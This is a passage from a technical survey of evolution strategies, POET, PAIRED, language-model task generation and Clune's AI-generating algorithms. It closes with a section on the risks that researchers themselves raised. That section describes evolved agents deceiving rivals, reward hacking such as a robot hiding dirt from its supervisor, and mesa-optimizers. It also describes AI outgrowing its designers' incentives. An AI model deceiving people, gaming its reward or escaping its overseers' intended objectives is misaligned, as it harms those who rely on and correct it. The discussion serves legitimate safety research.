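The genetic algorithm outscored random search on all 13 games, significantly on nine, so selection did contribute. But it came first only on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, the three games on which random search also beat DQN, so those wins reflect the games as much as evolution. On Skiing and Venture, its first generation beat DQN before any selection had taken place. Such and colleagues concluded that good networks can be surprisingly common near random starting weights, and that sampling nearby sometimes works better than following the gradient.

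The choice of search method mattered more on other tasks. The genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES to train the humanoid, which then walked slightly worse. In an image-based version of the deceptive maze, the genetic algorithm, ES, DQN and a close relative of A3C all failed when trained to maximize reward. The genetic algorithm succeeded when it selected for novelty instead.

### Safe mutations

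Adding noise to every weight of a deep network often destroys its abilities, but changing only a few weights at a time would take too many generations. Some weights are far more sensitive than others, since a change near the input can affect every later layer. Lehman and colleagues therefore measured mutations by their effect on a network's outputs. They called a mutation safe if the offspring still responded much as its parent did, whether or not that behaviour was harmful.

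The program first records some of the parent's inputs and outputs. In the simpler version, it picks a random mutation and rescales it until the outputs for those inputs change by a chosen amount. The more precise version uses backpropagation to estimate how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and divides the noise by that sensitivity. Suppose the noise for two weights is 0.05 each, and the outputs have a sensitivity of 10 to one weight and 0.1 to the other. The program changes the sensitive weight by 0.005 and the other by 0.5, so each change shifts the outputs by about 0.05. The sensitivity calculation doesn't use the score, so it limits the size of a mutation without favouring changes that improve performance.

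Lehman and colleagues tested the method in a maze, using distance along the correct route as the fitness function to avoid a deceptive score. One gradient-based variant solved the maze significantly more often than ordinary mutation in networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers, the largest of which had about a million weights. It had done no better than ordinary mutation in a smaller, 16-layer network, where other variants worked better. Lehman and colleagues couldn't predict which variant would suit a given task.

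### Why evolution strategies receded

Qiu and colleagues attribute the later neglect of ES to pessimism about whether it could scale as language models grew to billions of weights. A 2019 theoretical analysis had found that the complexity of exploring in weight space rises with the square of the number of weights.

The tasks changed too. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of existing text, and backpropagation can compute a gradient for this directly, so the advantage of ES with long episodes and delayed rewards matters little here. Developers later used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models already trained on text, but they mostly chose gradient-based methods such as PPO and GRPO.

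ES also runs inefficiently on graphics processors, which are fastest when they apply the same weights to many inputs at once. ES gives every noisy copy of the network its own weights, so the processor spends much of its time moving weights in and out of memory.

### Low-rank noise

Qiu and colleagues reduced the memory needed by generating the noise from seeds one layer at a time and subtracting it again after each test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, addressed the speed with a method called EGGROLL. Most weights in a language model belong to large matrices. For an m × n matrix M, EGGROLL builds its noise from two thin matrices, A and B, with only r columns each:

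E = ABᵀ/√r

If M has 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary noise consists of about 16.8 million random numbers. With r = 1, A and B together have 8,192. The program also never has to construct the noisy matrix. For an input u, it can calculate the layer's output as

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

All copies share M, so the processor can do the computationally heavy multiplication for all of them together. The second term differs for each copy but takes little computation. The average of many such simple noise matrices can be complicated, so the update doesn't have to be as simple as each noise matrix.

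With large populations and models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times faster. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed of inference on the same hardware. Across 16 reinforcement learning environments, EGGROLL did better than OpenAI's version of ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using only 8-bit integers. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But the two models had different architectures, and the evolved one took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The extra computation may be worthwhile when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, but large language models need a great deal of both.

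The fine-tuning results were more practical. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a 14-billion-weight model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. Sarkar and colleagues found EGGROLL competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that for a matrix 4,096 wide, using low-rank noise with r = 1 adds only 0.098% to the variance of the gradient estimate. They also constructed a function on which the average update moves away from a maximum that ordinary gradient ascent would approach. This can happen because low-rank noise doesn't treat all directions in weight space alike. In tests on language models, raising r to 8 brought no reliable gain, while quadrupling the noise scale cut the average reward by 70% to 100%.

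### Why about 30 copies can be enough

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, write that success with a population of 30 broke a long-held assumption that ES needs thousands. Thirty random directions can't give an accurate gradient in a space with billions of dimensions. One proposed explanation for why small populations still work is that pretraining leaves a model with many better settings of its weights nearby, so even a small sample contains some. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that weights suited to many different tasks lie densely around the pretrained ones.

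That can't be the whole explanation. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used ES to train a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles. Early on, many of the 30 copies beat their parent. Later, all of them were usually worse, yet the parent kept improving, even though Salimans and colleagues had assumed that ES needs at least an occasional copy that beats its parent.

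The one-weight example shows how this can happen. At θ = 2.9 the score is −0.01. Adding noise of 1 and −1 produces copies that score −0.81 and −1.21, both far worse than the parent. But the copy with positive noise scores higher than the other, and the estimated gradient is (−0.81 + 1.21)/2 = 0.2, which equals the true gradient. Moving the weight by 0.1 times this estimate brings it to 2.92 and raises the score to −0.0064.

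In a space with billions of dimensions, all the noise vectors have nearly the same length, so moving away from good weights tends to lower each copy's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences in score can still show which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues tested this by scoring the same 300 random directions at different noise scales. Directions that did relatively well at small scales mostly did so at large ones too, even where every copy scored worse than the parent.

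With much smaller noise, some copies beat their parent, but training was slower. Tiny weight changes alter a few of a model's answers more or less at random, which obscures the real differences between directions. Moving only toward the best of the 30 copies also worked worse than averaging over all of them.

Dailey and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a model that, in simplified form, gives the expected improvement from one step as

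αs − α²K/(2N)

Here α is the step size, s measures how much useful slope the scores reveal, K is the total downward curvature over all directions, and N is the number of copies. More copies reduce the penalty for random movement but don't change the useful part. If the useful part is 1 point and the penalty is 3/N points, 3 copies produce no improvement, 30 produce 0.9 points and 300 produce 0.99. In the Sudoku experiment, the measured improvement levelled off at around 30 copies.

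The update is still almost entirely noise. By this calculation, a seven-billion-weight model moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. According to Dailey and colleagues, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that the total distance ES-tuned models moved was within a few percent of that of a random walk. At the Sudoku settings, such a walk would shift a typical weight by only about 0.002 in 500 steps.

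Random movement has little downside if most directions hardly affect the task, because K can then be small however many weights there are. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had already given evidence for this by showing that fine-tuning within a space of few dimensions could be as effective as adjusting every weight freely. Salimans and colleagues had also argued that the difficulty of a problem matters more than the size of the network. For example, feeding a network every input twice doubles the number of input weights but doesn't make the task harder.

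Kaya and Hashemi's results fit the idea that making updates more accurate stops helping beyond some point. They replaced mirrored pairs with a comparison between each copy's score and the average of the others, which needs one test per direction instead of two. Doubling the number of directions with the saved tests roughly halved the error in the update, but made no clear difference to the reward in 13 of 14 settings. Using the saved time for more updates improved the reward in 11 of the 14. On school mathematics problems, a 14-billion-weight model's score rose from 71.2% to 79.1% in the same training time.

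Fewer than thirty copies can sometimes be enough. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several capable models with only two copies per step, provided they did not normalize the scores. With two copies, normalization turns any unequal scores into 1 and −1, so a difference of one correct answer counts as much as a difference of fifty. They don't claim that two copies are enough in general.

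The result for fine-tuning does not carry over to all training from scratch. When Sarkar and colleagues trained their integer language model from scratch, a population of two did much worse than large populations. Dailey and colleagues, however, trained a 60,000-weight digit classifier from random weights with 16 copies.

Developers of frontier models still rely mainly on gradient training. Sarkar and colleagues describe backpropagation as the usual method for training and fine-tuning language models. Researchers have tuned models of up to 14 billion weights with ES, but those models had already acquired their language and most of their knowledge through gradient training.

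## POET, generated environments and AI-generating algorithms

In the experiments described so far, people chose the task and the algorithm searched for networks that could do it. Even for novelty search, someone had to build the maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that also searches for tasks, evolving obstacle courses while it trains walkers to cross them. Jeff Clune, a co-author, argued that year that generating environments could be part of the fastest route to general AI, by which Clune roughly meant AI at least as smart as humans.

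### How POET works

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a walker on it. The walker and the size of its network are the same as in the earlier Gymnasium example. A few numbers describe each course: the roughness of the ground, the number of stairs, and the ranges from which the program draws stump heights, gap widths and stair heights. The first pair is flat ground and a network with random weights.

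At every iteration, POET improves each network on its own course by one step of ES, using 512 noisy copies of it. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

At intervals, POET also makes new courses by mutating old ones whose walkers score at least 200. A mutation might raise the upper limit on stump height by 0.2 or on gap width by 0.4. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker, and POET discards the course unless this copy scores between 50 and 300. If the score is below 50, the course is probably too hard for the walker to make progress, and if it is above 300, the walker has little left to learn there. Among the courses that pass, POET favours those least like earlier ones. It measures difference in much the same way as novelty search, but compares descriptions of courses instead of behaviours. In the experiments, POET kept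 up to 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room.

POET also regularly tests every walker on every other active course, as it is and after one ES step there. If a walker from another course beats the current one, a copy of it replaces the current one. Quality diversity algorithms use the same kind of goal switching, but POET also creates the niches.

POET has no final course to reach, so its search through courses is open-ended. But each walker still maximizes a fixed reward that people wrote.

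### A walker that learned to stand up

One family of courses shows how transfer can help. On the initial flat ground, the walker learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, a mutation produced a course with small stumps, and a copy of the crouching walker started training there. At first it often tripped, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

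At iteration 1,175, this walker beat the crouching one on the original flat course, so POET copied it back. With further training there, it developed a faster gait that used less energy and scored 349. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off and trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, it never stood up and scored only 309.

The upright walker had spent 775 of its first 1,175 iterations on stumps, so the final score alone doesn't explain the result, as in MAP-Elites.

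### Courses that direct training could not solve

To test whether POET's indirect route was necessary, Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and ran ES on each one five times from random weights. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps, all far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

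A stronger comparison used a curriculum, a series of courses that led gradually from flat ground to the target course. At each stage, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one mutation step closer to its target value. The walker advanced when it reached 200 points, the score POET requires before a course can reproduce.

Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6 units, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in Gymnasium's hard version of the task are 2, 3 and 1. The curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold but failed on those that met two or three. POET solved courses of all three grades, taking an average of 638, 1,180 and 2,178 iterations after creating them. Without transfer, it never solved a course that met all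 three thresholds.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. Each curriculum run received as many ES steps as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, but POET had also trained many other walkers. With 20 active courses and 25,200 iterations, a full run could use about 500,000 ES steps. Since nobody could know beforehand which lineage would succeed, much of that computation arguably counts towards the result. The targets were also courses POET had already solved, so the experiment doesn't show that POET would reach a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues say POET doesn't guarantee this.

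### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it ran out of substantially new courses after about 20,000 iterations. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the short descriptions of courses with CPPNs, the pattern-producing networks that HyperNEAT also uses. Each CPPN takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. NEAT evolves these networks from simple ones, so early courses tend to be flat or sloping and later ones can be intricate.

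CPPNs have no fixed list of obstacle settings to compare, so Enhanced POET measures a course's novelty by how walkers rank on it. It runs all current and archived walkers on the course, ranks them by score and converts the ranks to numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. Scores beyond an upper or lower limit count as equal to that limit. For example, walkers A, B and C might rank in that order on flat ground because C wastes energy holding one leg up. On a course with stumps, the raised leg helps, and the order becomes C, B, A.

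| Course | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The distance between the flat course and the slope is 0, although they look different. The distance between the flat course and the stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. So a course counts as novel if it changes which walkers do well. On the original kind of course, this general measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety and difficulty.

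Enhanced POET also made transfer harder. A visiting walker must beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after an ES step. The share of transfer attempts that replaced a walker fell from about 50% to 22%, and the algorithm reached the same results with 20% less computation. This suggests that many of the earlier replacements were due to lucky scores.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET eventually solved. In the original POET this count levelled off, but in Enhanced POET it was still rising after 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The walkers remained specialists that usually failed on courses much newer than their own, and often on older ones too, so the rising count didn't mean that any one walker was gaining general ability.

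Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with direct training and a curriculum, this time using both ES and PPO. They picked 15 courses from early, middle and late in five runs. Both methods could solve early courses, but neither solved any of the late ones. Since PPO, a standard gradient method, also failed, the obstacle to direct training was not specific to ES.

### Generating environments with gradients

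POET evolves its courses, but environments can also be generated without evolution. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train a network that builds environments. They objected that POET wastes computation by creating many environments, testing every agent in each one and discarding the environments that fall outside hand-set limits.

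Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks with PPO. An adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. Two other networks, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to reach the goal. The protagonist is the network that the researchers actually want to train. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable score:

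regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

In practice, PAIRED calculates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score over several attempts from the antagonist's best score. The antagonist also trains to raise the regret, while the protagonist trains to lower it. If agents earn more for reaching the goal sooner, the scores might be as follows.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
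|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One turn beyond the protagonist's ability | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Long, winding route | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that trained only to lower the protagonist's score could wall off the goal. In PAIRED, neither a walled-off goal nor an easy maze would earn the adversary a reward. The highest reward tends to come from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to keep earning rewards, so no one needs to set limits like POET's 50 and 300 points.

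Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a purely hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. The researchers didn't run POET, because many of its parts are specific to the walker. As the closest substitute, they trained a population of hostile adversaries and agents, but this did no better than random layouts at producing agents that could solve long mazes.

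Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the networks reach a suitable equilibrium, the protagonist's policy minimizes the worst-case regret, but real training may not reach one. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that the method needed changes, such as a bonus for keeping the networks' choices varied, to perform about as well as competing methods that reuse earlier environments. Its tests included the bipedal walker.

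PAIRED may also help with alignment. The warehouse robot that learned to head for the brightest place would go to the wrong spot in a building with a dim loading dock. If the antagonist went to the dock, the regret would be high, and the adversary would learn to generate more buildings like that one. Dennis and colleagues similarly hoped that generated environments would expose troublesome cases before deployment. But this works only if the adversary can vary the lighting and the antagonist hasn't learned the same wrong goal. Generating environments can therefore reduce the risk of goal misgeneralization or leave it hidden, whether the generator uses evolution or gradients.

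### Language models as judges and authors of tasks

POET and PAIRED can both roughly measure whether a task is the right difficulty, but not whether it is worth learning. An agent might practise placing the same fork in slightly different positions forever. Formulas for interestingness have tended to fail by rewarding trivial differences, as novelty search did in the open maze. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, reasoning that it had learned human judgments from text.

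Their main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. A basic curriculum favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. OMNI also cut the chance of practising any task the language model labelled boring by a factor of 1,000. They ran a similar test in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. In both tests, they trained the agents with PPO and counted a task as learned at a success rate of 20%.

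| How the program chose tasks | Crafter tasks learned | Of the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model's choices worked almost as well as the researchers' own labels. This shows that the model could recognize the kinds of repetition the researchers had planted, but not that it could recognize a worthwhile task no one had thought of.

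In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent the tasks too. It reads descriptions of similar tasks that the agents have learned or failed, proposes a new one and writes the program for it, including the simulated world and the reward. Another query checks that the task is interestingly different from the most similar earlier ones. A gradient-based reinforcement learning method then trains a simulated robot, starting from the network that solved the most similar task. If the robot fails, the language model can revise the task, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward.

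In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed six. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the language model combined the two into one bridge, and a robot learned to cross it. When a robot couldn't push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't include pushing.

The language model also writes the test for whether a robot has succeeded. Faldor and colleagues consider this test less open to reward hacking than the reward, because it doesn't affect how the robot learns. But it determines which tasks enter the archive as solved, and so which networks later robots start from. In a study with 50 participants, human judgments agreed with the test only 72.7% of the time. A faulty test could therefore pass a bad solution on to later tasks.

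More recent work uses language models to simulate the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a single model that simulates seven categories of environment for language-model agents. For instance, if an agent types a command to delete a file, such a model can predict what the computer would display. Developers can add rare faults to the simulation, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained this way outperformed those trained only in real environments.

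The simulation may contradict itself, for example by listing the deleted file again a few steps later. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) attributes such errors partly to most language models writing from left to right, when the parts of an environment depend on one another in both directions. It proposes masked diffusion models, which do not have that restriction. An agent trained in a faulty simulation could learn to exploit the faults, much as an agent can exploit a faulty reward.

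### The case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune's *AI-GAs* contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover the necessary components, such as memory and planning, and then work out how to combine them. On the other, an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) starts from simple conditions and learns nearly everything. This approach has three pillars: learning the network architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the networks learn. Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

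One argument for this plan comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to train whole systems, which worked better. By 2019, automatic searches had also found some of the best network architectures for classifying images. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the rest of machine learning. In these cases, though, people still supplied the data and a clear measure of success. An AI-GA would have to create both, and Clune admitted that he didn't know what reward an open-ended environment generator should have.

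Clune's other main argument is that the approach has already worked once. Biological evolution is a simple process without foresight, and it produced the human mind. This shows that such a process can succeed, but not how easily, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however rare such planets are.

Evolution also took place across a whole planet over billions of years, so an AI-GA might need far more computation than is feasible. Clune answered that researchers could identify what made evolution productive and leave out the rest, while computers kept improving. POET was an early attempt at this. Clune conceded that the manual path was more efficient and that the necessary computing power did not yet exist, but he thought, with "high uncertainty", that an AI-GA would probably produce general AI first.

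Despite the biological argument, Clune insisted that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", because gradient methods could drive the outer loop too. Clune and colleagues had already used gradient descent to train a network that generated training data for another network. The second network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real examples, although the generated images looked nothing like digits. Clune also avoided the label for a tactical reason, as many machine learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss the proposal by association.

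### How the forecast has fared

In late 2026, the strongest AI systems are large language models. People chose their broad architecture, gradient descent set their weights, and much of their knowledge came from text that people wrote. They didn't emerge from an algorithm that generated its own environments from simple beginnings, so Clune's forecast about which approach would lead has not yet come true.

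The manual path didn't go quite as *AI-GAs* described it either. Clune listed dozens of components that researchers might have to discover and combine, but language models acquired many abilities through training on a few simple objectives. They can also learn a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and no one programmed that form of learning step by step. Clune had allowed that a few components might be enough, but wrote that this would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. His forecast is therefore hard to test, because a success for the manual path could also count as a success for AI-GAs. The narrower prediction, that general AI would arise in generated environments, is easier to judge, and current systems don't support it.

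Language models may still bring about much of what Clune proposed, since they now do a growing share of AI research. If they come to design architectures, learning algorithms and training environments largely by themselves, the result would be close to an AI-GA, but one that began with human text and gradient training. Such a system might still use evolutionary search, as some self-modifying coding agents already do. Even without evolution, it would search over learners in environments that no person had chosen.

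## The risks that evolution researchers named themselves

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune urged researchers to work on AI-generating algorithms but warned that this path to general AI is more dangerous than building it by hand. The same year, Lehman examined how known AI safety problems arise in evolutionary search. In 2020, Clune, Lehman and Adrien Ecoffet published a paper on the safety of open-ended search. All three worked on the methods they warned about. Their warnings rest mostly on argument and analogy, with few experiments.

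### Clune's warnings about AI-generating algorithms

Clune's largest concern was a sudden jump in ability. An AI-GA might produce little of interest until someone happened to combine the right components. The same amount of computation could then start a runaway process leading to intelligence above the human level, and the researcher might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but he thought it possible that nobody would anticipate the jump.

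He contrasted this with ordinary training, arguing that training a program to recognize images, play Go or generate text would not suddenly make it sentient, however much computation was used. The contrast is weaker for general ability, because today's language models gained much of their general ability from training on text.

A commenter on issue 63 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research, doubted the jump for a different reason. The commenter expected the search to produce gradually better learning algorithms until one tried to deceive people and failed, after which people would fix the problem or abandon the approach. This is reassuring only if early attempts at deception are clumsy enough to be noticed.

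Clune also expected an AI-GA's products to be less likely to share human values than a system built piece by piece, because people have less control over an AI-GA. The incentives that make an AI-GA most likely to succeed might also make its products more dangerous. A researcher who copies the ruthless competition of natural evolution could create deceptive agents without intending to. In a simulated world with a shared food supply, for example, agents that mislead their rivals about where the food is may leave more offspring. If such competition were the fastest route to general AI, or if people merely believed it was, some organizations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

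The danger in this example comes more from the competition than from the search method. Agents trained with gradient-based reinforcement learning in the same world, and rewarded for food, would also get more reward by deceiving rivals. But an AI-GA may generate the environments itself, so the agents could end up competing without anyone having decided that they should.

Clune was less certain about opacity. Engineers who assemble a system from parts know roughly what each part is for, whereas an AI-GA would produce one very large black box. But he pointed out that even the small networks of 2019 were hard to understand, and that larger ones might be so opaque that any extra opacity from an AI-GA would make no practical difference. Researchers might eventually figure out how such a system works, but they would need that understanding at about the time they first produced a very powerful one,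 which could be years before they had it.

Clune's last concern was that the simulated agents might suffer. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution that led to human intelligence, and an algorithm that imitates that process might repeat the suffering if its agents can feel. Clune saw no good reason to rule out feeling in sufficiently complex agents. He noted that any method of building AI raises the question of whether the AI can feel. The questions unique to AI-GAs are whether it is acceptable to create suffering agents on the way to the one people want, and whether to ban algorithms that do so.

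Rohin Shah, who edited the newsletter, thought that AI-GAs closely resemble mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal may differ from the one used in training. Researchers usually discuss such a system as an unwanted by-product, but an AI-GA is supposed to produce a powerful inner optimizer. Shah regretted that Clune had called for safety research without proposing ways to reduce the risks. The comparison matters only if an outer search does most of the designing, and *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that it will not.

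Clune anticipated being asked why he was promoting research he considered more dangerous. He answered that technology does more good than harm on balance, though he conceded that this one could be an exception. He also argued that society would be better prepared if it knew about this path to general AI, and he found it hard to imagine that people wouldn't pursue AI-GAs if they were the fastest path. He reported that very intelligent people had disagreed with his decision to publish.

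### Five known problems in an evolved robot

Lehman started from five problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 for machine learning in general. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, and Lehman asked what would change if evolution had produced the robot's controller.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Complication in evolutionary work |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase on its way to a mess | Simulated test worlds seldom contain anything fragile |
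| Reward hacking | Make new messes to earn points for cleaning them | Experimenters patch the fitness function by trial and error |
| Scalable oversight | Hide dirt under a rug because its supervisor only glances at the room | Careful inspection costs too much to guide the whole search |
| Safe exploration | Break things while learning not to | A mutated copy of a safe controller may be unsafe |
| Distributional shift | Behave badly in an office unlike those in training | Experimenters often test robots only where they trained them |

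Several of the complications come from research habits. A typical experiment puts a wheeled robot in an enclosure containing only walls and the objects it needs for its task, so it can't damage anything of value. This is convenient for studying search, but we can infer almost nothing from a robot's good record there about how it would behave in an office full of people and vases. Lehman suggested that researchers add fragile objects or deep holes to the standard mazes.

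The problem of safe exploration is more closely tied to how evolution works. An evolutionary search has to run each new controller to score it, and a mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe. In simulation, a fall only wastes computing time, but a robot that walks well in a simulator often needs further tuning in the real world. If an evolution strategy tested 30 noisy copies of a controller per round for 100 rounds, and one copy in a thousand were dangerous, the robot would run three dangerous controllers on average.

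Gradient-based reinforcement learning also explores by trial and error, so it has this problem too. But it usually adds randomness to the actions, and an engineer can limit how far each action departs from the one the current network would otherwise take. Noise in the weights is harder to limit, because a small change may have no effect in most situations and a large effect in one. The safe mutations that Lehman and others developed in 2017 address this by measuring how much a mutation changes a network's outputs, and Lehman proposed adapting such methods to avoid accidents. However, they measure the change only on recorded inputs. If a robot's recorded inputs include no encounters with children, a mutation that changes how it moves around children could pass as safe.

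A robot that learns during its own lifetime may also explore unsafely in this inner loop of learning, after the evolutionary search has finished. For example, evolution may have given it a strategy for exploring unfamiliar places that leads it down a staircase in a new building.

Lehman's most general remedy was to involve people in the selection, since most of the five problems come from writing a fitness function once and then leaving the search alone. But this takes too much human attention in a large search. If a search tests 1,000 networks per generation for 1,000 generations, a person who spends ten seconds on each would need 116 days of continuous work. Researchers would therefore have to train a model to predict human judgments, and evolution could then exploit that model's errors as it does those of any other fitness function.

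The paper also described ways evolution could help. Quality diversity algorithms can search for many different situations in which a system fails, whether or not evolution produced that system, and the courses generated by POET could test controllers trained elsewhere. Lehman also noted that natural evolution had in some sense solved several of these problems. For instance, fear makes animals explore more carefully, and empathy helps people understand what others want from them.

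### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues adapted a scheme from earlier safety research to describe where open-ended search can go wrong. It separates the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter hopes for, including that nobody is harmed, from the explicit incentives, which are what the program rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, they also have agent incentives, much as animals have hunger.

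A mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives leads to reward hacking, and in open-ended search the two start out further apart. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but an open-ended search for general intelligence may reward survival and reproduction, on the theory that these once led to intelligence. In Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s, programs competed to survive and copy themselves in a shared memory. Starting from one program written by hand, evolution produced parasites, and then parasites that exploited those parasites, though neither was specified in the explicit incentives.

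Ecoffet and colleagues argued that such indirect incentives are harder to control. They compared the experimenter to someone regulating an economy rather than designing a product. Their evidence from biology was mixed. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and selective breeding tamed foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

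The fox breeders selected directly for tameness and could check every animal against that fixed objective. The people who released the toads instead changed one part of an ecosystem and hoped for a particular result. These examples suggest that evolution itself is quite controllable when someone selects for the desired trait, and that the trouble starts when the incentives are indirect. But they are only a few cases, and tameness is easier to recognize than most of what people want from an AI.

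### Whether escaping the incentives is good

Most safety research treats a gap between the training objective and an agent's own goals as a danger. Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that for humans this gap also made good things possible. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but the people it produced had desires that only roughly served that end, along with the ability to reason. They used reason to question their desires, invented birth control, and came to care about justice, art and friendship. A society that optimized ruthlessly for reproduction would have eliminated most of these as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people escaped evolution's incentives, and an AI might likewise come to value more than its designers specified.

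The paper weighed this hope against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of ability with almost any goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips. It might understand that paperclips are trivial and still have no reason to stop. Ecoffet and colleagues accepted that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support and that such a machine seems possible. The human case therefore shows that an agent can outgrow its incentives, but not that intelligent agents generally will.

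People consider their escape from evolution's pressure to reproduce a success, but they judge it by the values they acquired in escaping. If evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would count as a serious alignment failure. An AI that outgrew its training might similarly approve of what it had become, while the people who built it did not. Humans would then be in the designer's position, so the analogy gives no reason to expect a result they would like.

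One way out would be moral realism, the view that some ethical rules are objectively true. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that if it is correct, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach the same moral judgments as people. But philosophers dispute moral realism, and even an agent that recognized a moral truth might not care about it. Still, the argument exposes an assumption in safety research that the stated objective deserves to be preserved. If the objective is a crude stand-in, such as survival in a simulated world, people should not want an agent to follow it forever.

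### Experiments on control

Ecoffet and colleagues offered few firm recommendations but proposed several experiments that researchers could do while the stakes were low. One would measure how predictable an open-ended search is by running POET for a while, saving its complete state, and continuing from that point many times with different random seeds. If nearly all the continuations produced upright walkers, that outcome would be predictable even if every obstacle course looked different. Evolution researchers had already studied the role of chance in this way, though not with safety in mind.

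A second experiment would test whether anyone can steer such a search. A learning program would receive an exact statement of the desired result and try to find the explicit incentives that lead to it. This sets aside the difficulty of writing down what people want, so the experiment would show whether a search can be too chaotic to control even when the goal is clear.

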